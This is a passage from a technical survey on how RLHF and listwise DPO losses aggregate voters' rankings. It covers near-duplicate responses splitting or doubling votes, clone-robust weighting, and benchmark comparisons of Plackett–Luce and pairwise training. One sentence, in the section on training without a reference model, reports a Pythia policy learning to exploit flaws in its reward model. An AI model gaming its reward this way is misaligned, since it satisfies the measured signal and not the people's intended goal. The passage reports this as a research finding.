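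The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it provides little evidence of how often the mechanism matters, because it used one prompt, simulated annotators and slates with a fixed three-to-one imbalance.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might be more robust. The conversion doesn't help if the pairs only record that the favourite beat each of the others. On a fixed slate, a beats b n(a) times and loses to it n(b) times, so Bradley–Terry reproduces the plurality worths exactly. With random slates of two kinds, the threshold is again F. The developer needs to ask voters how they would order the responses they did not choose.

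In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with less extreme copies. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four language-model judges picked favourites from slates of two or three answers. The test measured the odds of a judge picking an outsider over a given model. It compared slates where the third answer came from that model's sibling (another version or size) with slates where it came from an unrelated model of similar strength. Pooled over prompts, the sibling raised the outsider's log odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). If siblings were perfect duplicates that split their votes evenly, the rise would be log 2, or 0.69.

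Even this small effect may come partly from siblings doing well on the same prompts. Within prompts, the average rise was 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed ratings by 1,396 people who saw two to four answers at once, and found clear vote-splitting for only one pair of siblings, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. So these results agree with Xu and colleagues' experiment on the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in that experiment looks exceptionally large.

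### The same twins under three fits

The size and direction of near-duplicates' effect depend on what the developer asks voters to report. Suppose a slate contains two near-identical responses, a and a′, and a third response, b. A share p of voters prefer both a and a′ to b, the rest prefer b to both, and voters split evenly between a and a′.

With best-of-three data, each twin gets p/2 of the votes and b gets 1 − p. With all pairs, each twin beats b in a share p of comparisons and ties with the other twin, so Bradley–Terry fits the data exactly by giving each twin p/(1 − p) times the worth of b. For Plackett–Luce on full rankings, set each twin's worth to 1 and call b's worth x. Matching the actual and expected number of stages b wins gives

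1 − p = x/(2 + x) + p × x/(1 + x).

Setting x = 1 gives p = 4/9, the point at which all three responses tie.

| Fit | Twins outrank b when p exceeds | Worth of each twin relative to b when p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| Bradley–Terry on all pairs | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Plackett–Luce on full rankings | 4/9 | 2 |

When two of three responses are near-duplicates, best-of-three data split the votes for these twins between them. Plackett–Luce on full rankings instead counts a preference for the twins twice, because a voter who likes them picks a twin over the third response, b, at two successive stages, while a voter who likes b picks it over the twins only once. Splitting each ranking into pairs weights the two voters equally, because each then supplies two comparisons between b and a twin.

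*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives a plurality example that falls between the first two thresholds. Response *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38, but adding a copy of *a* splits the 62 votes into 28 and 34, so *b* wins with 38.

The best-of-three rewards correctly describe the votes. Suppose the starting model produces the three responses equally often and 60% of voters prefer the twins. With β = 1, the tuned model would produce a twin 60% of the time, matching the population. With β = 10, it would produce a twin only 10% of the time. Tuning uses each response's reward as a measure of its merit, but the reward reflects how many votes the response received on a particular slate.

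### When one copy is slightly worse

The effect of a near-duplicate depends on whether the twins split votes evenly. A visibly worse copy helps the original under Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce when they are fitted to the whole ranking, but makes no difference under plurality. In the first section's example, reply c was b with a spelling mistake, and adding it moved the majority's favourite, a, out of first place under both fits. With best-of-three data, a stays first because nobody chooses c, so c takes no votes from b.

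*Obvious Independence of Clones* proves that adding near-duplicates of the trailing response can overturn any Borda lead, provided at least one voter prefers that response to the leader. If a share s of voters prefer response b to response a, and everyone ranks b just above its worse copies, b overtakes a once there are more than 1/s − 2 copies. On a slate of nine with seven such copies, b needs support from just over a ninth of the voters.

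Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw the same reversal when they simulated the whole procedure with their colour version of this example. Standard RLHF gave red (b) almost no probability when the only other option was blue (a), but nearly all of it once they added green (c).

Real near-copies seem to fall between the two cases. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models. When they did choose, their votes were more lopsided than Bradley–Terry scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. A developer therefore can't assume that voters choose at random between two similar answers.

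### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Copying a response can also change how responses unlike it rank. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct a population in which copying c changes the Bradley–Terry winner from a to b. A simplified version has four voters who rank a > b > c, three who rank b > c > a and three who rank c > a > b. Response a has 11 pairwise wins, b has 10 and c has 9. If a copy of c is added and voters split evenly between c and the copy, b gains seven wins and a gains only four, so b leads by 17 to 15. The Plackett–Luce winner on full rankings also changes from a to b. With best-of-K data, a stays first with four votes because the copy splits only c's votes.

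Their remedy is the weighted loss mentioned earlier, which gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. It represents each response as a point in a feature space and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. If the space is the unit square and three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy split the remaining 0.42.

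Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy then changes every existing reward by an arbitrarily small amount, and that the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original. In the ten-voter example, halving the weights of c and its copy puts a back in first place. The theorem assumes that the data give the correct population share for every pair, and that responses with nearby features get similar rewards from every voter.

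The second assumption rules out the spelling mistake that everybody notices. If a has weight 1/2 and b and c have 1/4 each, b's weighted average win rate is 0.575 and a's is 0.55, so b still comes first.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and then simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted fit. They do not claim that natural answers would form such distinct groups. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the chosen features and distance, so the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must still decide which responses count as close.

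The theorem covers pairwise losses, and a Plackett–Luce stage is not a sum over pairs. The obvious adaptation multiplies each response's worth by its weight wherever it appears in the likelihood. For best-of-K data on a fixed slate, this amounts to dividing each response's vote share by its weight. If the twins have weight 1/4 each and b has 1/2, the threshold returns to 1/2. But in the spelling example, the correction divides b's 40% by 1/4 and a's 60% by 1/2, so b ranks above a, the majority's favourite.

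For full rankings, the adaptation makes things worse. The twins already gain from the way Plackett–Luce counts their supporters, and the correction raises their rewards further, so the threshold falls from 4/9 to 3/10. A developer with full rankings would do better to split each ranking into all its pairs and apply Procaccia and colleagues' loss to those. Their theorem covers this approach if everyone ranks the same slate.

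The developer can also merge near-copies by keeping only the highest-placed member of each group in each ranking. The twins then become one response, and a simple majority decides between that response and b. This also works for the spelling mistake. However, merging requires a cut-off for similarity, and a tiny change in wording can move a response across it.

Choosing a different voting rule can also reduce sensitivity to copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested rules on real rankings, including the Habermas Machine data, and found that plurality and Borda changed their results more often than instant runoff and Ranked Pairs did. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices, while Ranked Pairs builds an order from the largest majorities down. Turning the output of either rule into rewards requires further work.

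Reward learning could keep the best-of-K format but use a different statistical model. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) let the errors in perceived rewards be correlated, so that a voter who likes one twin tends to like the other. They prove that best-of-three choices can identify the correlations, but pairwise choices cannot. Best-of-K choices thus contain the information needed to recognise twins, even though fitting Plackett–Luce to them gives misleading results about twins. On real data, they found only modest gains in predicting preferences, such as 68% accuracy against 66% for rankings of sushi. The method must also estimate a correlation for every pair of responses, which is impractical when each response appears in only one slate.

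### Slates sampled from one model

Developers often fill a slate by sampling the same model several times. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies are common in these slates because a model concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering, and a single answer can appear as several paraphrases. The number of copies therefore reflects how the model samples rather than what voters want.

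The next table uses Xu and colleagues' two kinds of response to show how this affects each fit. It gives the share of voters who must prefer the kind the model produces more often for that kind to get the higher reward. The figures for full rankings assume that voters place all responses of their preferred kind first and order the responses within each kind at random.

| Slate size | Common kind's share of samples | Best of K | Bradley–Terry on all pairs | Plackett–Luce on full rankings |
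|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 60.0% | 50% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 66.3% | 50% | 44.5% |
| 9 | 80% | 76.9% | 50% | 39.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 83.7% | 50% | 36.3% |

With slates of nine responses, best-of-K can penalise a kind of answer that three quarters of voters prefer, because the model already produces it most of the time. Plackett–Luce on full rankings can reward the kind of answer the model usually produces, even when 60% of voters prefer a different kind.

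The two errors would develop differently if the developer tuned the model, sampled new slates from it and repeated the process. Under best-of-K, a kind of response needs more voter support to stay ahead as it becomes more common, so it eventually falls behind in the fitted rewards. Under full-ranking Plackett–Luce, it needs less support as it becomes more common, so an early advantage tends to grow. All-pairs Bradley–Terry avoids both errors here, but only because voters have no shared preference between responses of the same kind.

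It is unclear how well that describes samples from one model. In human comparisons of text summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that choices between two samples from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, though the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone. Developers who sample their slates from one model could test this by showing some voters a slate with a near-copy and others the same slate with an unrelated response in place of the near-copy, then comparing the votes for the remaining responses.

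## Listwise versions of direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) for pairs of responses and derived a Plackett–Luce version for rankings in an appendix. DPO has no separate reward model, but the tuned model's probabilities imply a reward for every response, so DPO is also a voting rule.

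### Replacing rewards with probabilities

The derivation starts from the tuning objective in the first section, which penalises drift from a fixed reference model, normally the model before tuning. Here β is the weight on that penalty, the inverse of the β in earlier sections, so DPO's default of 0.1 corresponds to 10 there. Let π(a) be the probability that the tuned model, or *policy*, gives to response a, and let π_ref(a) be the reference model's probability. At the optimum,

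π(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z.

The normalising term Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible text, but solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

Call the first term the *implied reward*, s(a). The worth e^r(a) is then e^s(a) × Z^β. At every stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking, each response still on the slate has the same factor Z^β in its worth, so the factor cancels. The loss for one ranking is therefore the earlier Plackett–Luce loss with s in place of r:

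loss = −Σ [ s(chosen) − log Σ e^s(remaining) ].

With two responses it is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the policy can give each response any probability. Then for any rewards r, the policy with π(a) proportional to π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) has implied rewards equal to r up to an added constant. Minimising the loss over policies therefore gives the same reward gaps as fitting Plackett–Luce directly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, ignoring added constants, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy if the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

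Listwise DPO thus behaves like the Plackett–Luce fit. With free rewards and complete rankings, it respects unanimous preferences but can put a majority's favourite last, as in the earlier 22-voter profile. If voters name only a favourite, it can favour the minority's kind of answer, as Xu and colleagues proved.

Listwise DPO also inherits the failures of linear rewards. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, apart from the normalising term. The implied reward is then a weighted sum of the same features, so the earlier four-response example, in which the fit reverses a unanimous preference, also applies to these policies.

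DPO differs from the two-step procedure in how it treats unranked texts. Suppose the reference model gives a, b and c 10% each. A policy that gives them 20%, 10% and 5% has the same loss as one that gives them 2%, 1% and 0.5%, although the second policy produces unranked texts 96.5% of the time. A separate reward model would score those texts too, and its scores would determine how much probability they get.

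### Reward order and policy order

A response with a higher implied reward can still be less likely than its rival, because the tuned model's odds also depend on the reference model:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((s(a) − s(b))/β).

Suppose every voter prefers a to b, and training makes the implied reward for a 0.1 higher than for b. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a over b by e, about 2.7. If b is five times as likely as a under the reference model, it is still 5/e, or about 1.8, times as likely after tuning. The reward satisfies Pareto optimality, but the policy still produces b more often, even though every voter prefers a.

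To reverse the reference model's order, the reward gap must exceed β log 5, which is about 0.16 when β is 0.1. If the gap is only 0.1, β must be below 0.062. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) give the same condition for a whole ranking in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. For every adjacent pair that the reference model orders the wrong way, β can be at most the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference model's odds against the better response.

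Real texts can differ in probability by far more than a factor of five. If each extra token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of one half, a response with 20 more tokens is about a million times less likely. With β at 0.1, its reward would have to be 1.39 higher to compensate. In the first section's example, the Plackett–Luce reward gap on the pair where all five voters agreed was only 1.29. But the probability of one exact text is an imperfect guide to behaviour, since a longer answer can usually be worded in more ways.

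Haldar and colleagues measured policy order directly by ranking five fixed responses to each prompt by their average log-probability per token. Before tuning, the open language model Qwen2.5-7B ranked 67.9% of the pairs on held-out prompts in the target order. After training with Plackett–Luce DPO, the share was 68.5%, a net gain of about 22 pairs out of 3,690. The implied rewards may have changed more, because they measure only the change from the reference model.

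With a free policy and complete rankings, a unanimous preference for one response over another guarantees that training raises the preferred response's odds relative to the other. Two-step RLHF gives the same limited guarantee when it reaches its optimum, since both methods use the same drift penalty. But with only one ranking per prompt, the loss has no finite minimum for any positive β, so whether the policy's ordering of the responses changes depends on when developers stop training.

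### Training without a reference model

Removing the reference model brings the two orders closer together. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, which introduced PRO, one of the first listwise methods. PRO uses the Plackett–Luce loss but scores each response by its average log-probability per token. It also adds a supervised loss that raises the probability of the top-ranked response. For a list of K responses, the weight on this loss is 0.05 × (K − 1)², which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.8 for lists of five.

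PRO's supervised loss is meant to keep the text fluent, but it also rewards the top response in each ranking a second time. When voters disagree, PRO therefore combines Plackett–Luce with some plurality voting. The supervised loss also discourages the policy from lowering the probabilities of all the ranked responses together.

SimPO, a 2024 method for pairs, also uses the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. Its loss asks the preferred response to win by a margin γ:

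loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected) − γ).

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of this method by replacing the drift penalty with a bonus for varied output. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/β), so ranking responses by probability gives the same order as ranking them by reward. The normalising term cancels as before. Their derivation covers only pairs, but the same cancellation occurs at every Plackett–Luce stage.

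SimPO's division by length does not follow from that derivation, and it makes the score order match the order of average log-probability per token, which can differ from the order of total probability. For example, a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 scores higher than a 50-token response with an average of −1.2, even though the longer response is e^40 times less likely. Dividing by length doesn't change the voting rule, because an unconstrained policy can still produce any gaps between scores. A Plackett–Luce loss on these scores, with no supervised term or margin, therefore still gives the Plackett–Luce fit.

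The reference model can also keep training stable. Çağatan and Akgün tested the objective without it in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses as it learns. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model at every setting they tried and never outperformed its starting point. Training with the drift penalty remained stable even at a higher learning rate.

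### Which places in the ranking count

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) connects DPO to learning-to-rank losses. It keeps DPO's implied rewards and compares several losses for training on a list of responses. The logistic loss on all pairs is Bradley–Terry DPO. With two responses and unconstrained rewards, the hinge loss gives a reward gap of 1 whether the vote splits 60–40 or 90–10, so the gap depends little on the size of the majority.

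Their preferred method, LiPO-λ, multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by

|2^ψ(a) − 2^ψ(b)| × |1/log(1 + τ(a)) − 1/log(1 + τ(b))|.

Here ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is a response's place in the policy's current ranking. A pair in places 1 and 2 gets about 21 times the weight of a pair in places 7 and 8 with the same difference in labels. LiPO-λ therefore puts more weight at the top of the list, whereas Plackett–Luce initially puts the most weight at the bottom. The earlier swap proof of Pareto optimality does not cover LiPO-λ, because swapping two scores also changes the weights.

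Computing the labels can resolve disagreements between people before training begins. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate each response's probability of beating each of the others, and set the response's label to the average. If a developer pooled people's comparisons this way, the labels would rank responses by Borda count, and a Plackett–Luce model later fit to the sorted labels would reproduce that ranking.

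Several newer methods use only part of the ranking. *STAIF* (2026) keeps just the first Plackett–Luce stage, in which the best response competes with all the others. *Beyond Pairwise* tests the first two stages, and also a different statistical model, Mallows-RMJ, which depends on the order of the rewards but not their sizes. For a complete ranking, the Mallows-RMJ loss is a weighted sum over adjacent pairs:

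loss ∝ Σ (K − i) × σ(s(place i + 1) − s(place i)).

In a list of five, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. The penalty for each misordered pair levels off as the gap grows, so a few badly wrong labels do less harm.

*Beyond Pairs* (2026) handles ties by comparing each response only with those in strictly worse groups. If a and b tie above c, the loss compares each of them with c but not with each other. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) keeps the standard Plackett–Luce form and applies it to ranked video captions, while *Follow the Winners* (2026) uses the standard form as one option in a broader method for reinforcement learning.

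Wu and colleagues allow for errors in the ranking by mixing two Plackett–Luce losses:

loss = (1 − ρ) × loss(observed ranking) + ρ × loss(worst ranking).

The worst ranking is the one with the highest loss under the current policy. It provably lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so finding it doesn't require searching every possible ranking. The added loss shrinks large score gaps and treats all responses alike. The swap argument therefore still applies, and a fit with free rewards cannot reverse a unanimous preference, though it may produce a tie.

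Haldar and colleagues propose a family of losses called f-RPO. Each place in the ranking has one weight for when its response counts as preferred and another for when it counts as rejected. In a list of five, from first place to last, the preferred weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the rejected weights are 0, 0.04, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.54. Let B be the sum of a response's preferred weights over all voters, and A the sum of its rejected weights. If each implied reward can vary freely, the reverse-KL version gives the response the reward log(B/A).

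This new voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality because a response that every voter ranks higher than another has a larger B and a smaller A. Unlike Plackett–Luce, it puts the majority's favourite first in the 22-voter profile. But in the earlier contest between groups of five and four, both rules elect the compromise that nobody ranked first.

The total-variation version of f-RPO raises a response's reward without limit if B exceeds A and lowers it without limit if A exceeds B. With unlimited training, it therefore only sorts responses into two groups. Haldar and colleagues prove that both versions preserve the true order, but their theorem allows ties and assumes that a single utility function determines every ranking.

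DPO training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implied reward is zero. If the rewards can move independently, the first update works like a positional scoring rule. The table gives the points for each place in a list of five, scaled so that first place earns 1 and last place 0.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the best and worst only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
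| All pairs, logistic or hinge | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0 |
| PRO with its supervised loss | 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Plackett–Luce, first two stages | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f-RPO, either version | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0 |

The PRO row assumes that the responses start equally likely and that the supervised loss is averaged over tokens. LiPO-λ is missing because its weights also depend on the labels and on a current ranking. Mallows-RMJ starts as plurality voting, even on complete rankings, because each middle response gains from beating the one below almost as much as it loses to the one above. Later updates depend on how far the scores have moved, but developers stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, so the early updates matter.

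### Comparisons with pairwise training

The next table compares pairwise and Plackett–Luce training in five studies. Kendall's τ and Spearman's correlation measure agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Study | Model | Responses ranked | Source of rankings | Measure | Pairwise | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 3 | Reward model | Reward score | 64.1 | 68.0 (PRO) |
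| Liu and colleagues, dialogue | T5-large | 8 | Reward model | Win rate | 44.8% | 43.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenAssistant | T5-large | 3 | People | Win rate | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| *Beyond Pairwise* | Llama-3-8B | Top 2 of 5 | Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate | 38.5% | 47.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | AI ratings | Kendall's τ | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4 | AI ratings | Kendall's τ | 0.316 | 0.362 |
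| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | Reward model | Spearman's correlation | 0.448 | 0.453 |

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Longer rankings cannot fully explain PRO's lead over DPO, since PRO also led on the original pairs, 55.4 to 52.8. When Song and colleagues added a response from the weaker model Alpaca instead of one from ChatGPT, DPO led slightly, 59.3 to 58.7.

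Liu and colleagues found no advantage for Plackett–Luce over all-pairs DPO, but LiPO-λ did better than both. Human raters chose its summaries as best 40% of the time, against 19% for all-pairs DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. The OpenAssistant test is the only one in the table that used lists ranked by people. It had 155 validation prompts, so the two-percentage-point gap between the pairwise and Plackett–Luce fits amounts to about three prompts.

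Newer studies use stronger language models and usually five responses per prompt, with Plackett–Luce DPO as a baseline to beat. *Beyond Pairwise* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts, and had AI judges compare the results with answers from GPT-4 models:

| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
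|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best and worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| Plackett–Luce on top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ on top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

Plackett–Luce wins by more than seven points on plain AlpacaEval, but its advantage disappears after the length adjustment and under the newer judge. This suggests that the gain came partly from longer answers and partly from the choice of judge. SimPO, trained only on pairs, has the best length-adjusted score, 44.2%.

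All-pairs DPO did worse than Plackett–Luce in the same study, even after the length adjustment, when it scored 33.0%. That run used every pair implied by the top two places and took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for Plackett–Luce. The model may have overfitted, as InstructGPT's reward model did on shuffled pairs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood. Longer rankings didn't clearly help either. With Mallows-RMJ, training on the top four places instead of the top two changed the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.0% to 51.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

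Haldar and colleagues trained on 1,675 prompts and gave pairwise and listwise DPO the same number of optimisation steps. Plackett–Luce DPO did slightly better than pairwise DPO at all three model sizes they compared. Their own losses did better, and the total-variation version reached a correlation of 0.486 on the 7B model. On AlpacaEval prompts, an 8B Llama model beat its untuned version 55.3% of the time after total-variation training, but only 48.6% after Plackett–Luce DPO. All methods used β = 0.1, but the same β can allow different amounts of drift from the reference model under different losses, which may explain some of the gap.

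When Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings by moving a lower-ranked response to first place in every list, Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.04 with pairwise DPO, 0.10 with Plackett–Luce and 0.15 with their robust loss. Swapping the closest adjacent pair in every list did much less harm. They attribute the difference to the early stages, which they say dominate the likelihood. But at equal rewards the bottom of the ranking has more weight, so a simpler explanation is that moving a response to first place can shift it several places, while an adjacent swap shifts two responses by only one place each.

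They also trained policies on newly generated responses that a reward model ranked. Without the robust loss, training on lists of four instead of pairs slightly lowered the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen ones, from 7.8% to 5.9% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 25.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3-8B. With the best robust setting for each list length, Qwen3-8B reached 27.7% with pairs and 28.9% with lists of four. Most of the improvement therefore came from the robust loss rather than the longer lists.

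### Rankings from a single judge

In most of these experiments, one reward model or one set of AI ratings supplied a single ranking for each prompt, so there was no disagreement to aggregate. With free rewards, Plackett–Luce and all-pairs Bradley–Terry both reproduce that ranking, so they automatically satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Differences in the benchmark scores must come from something else, such as how well each loss handles errors, shares information across prompts or avoids overfitting.

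People may have disagreed when they supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. Fitting that model resolved their disagreement, and changing the DPO loss afterwards cannot recover the minority's view from the ranking. Haldar and colleagues removed more uncertainty by keeping only lists in which adjacent responses differed by at least 0.5 in reward. This gives a cleaner test of learning a known order, but it leaves out the close calls on which voters are most likely to split.

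Win rates and rank correlations do not measure PO or PMC. A method can raise its average win rate while reversing preferences that everyone shares, and a correlation with one judge's ranking cannot show whether the policy follows the majority of a group. Testing the axioms requires rankings of the same responses from several identified people. The Habermas Machine data used by Nasipuri and colleagues include such rankings, but they counted reversals by linear reward models, not by language models tuned with DPO.

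Researchers could compare listwise and pairwise DPO on the same data. They would train one policy on each group's full rankings and another on all the pairs those rankings imply, using the same reference model and giving each ranking equal total weight. They could then count how often each policy reverses a unanimous or majority preference, first in its implied rewards and then in its probabilities. A reversal in the implied rewards would suggest that the fit caused it, while a reversal only in the probabilities would suggest that the reference model and β did.
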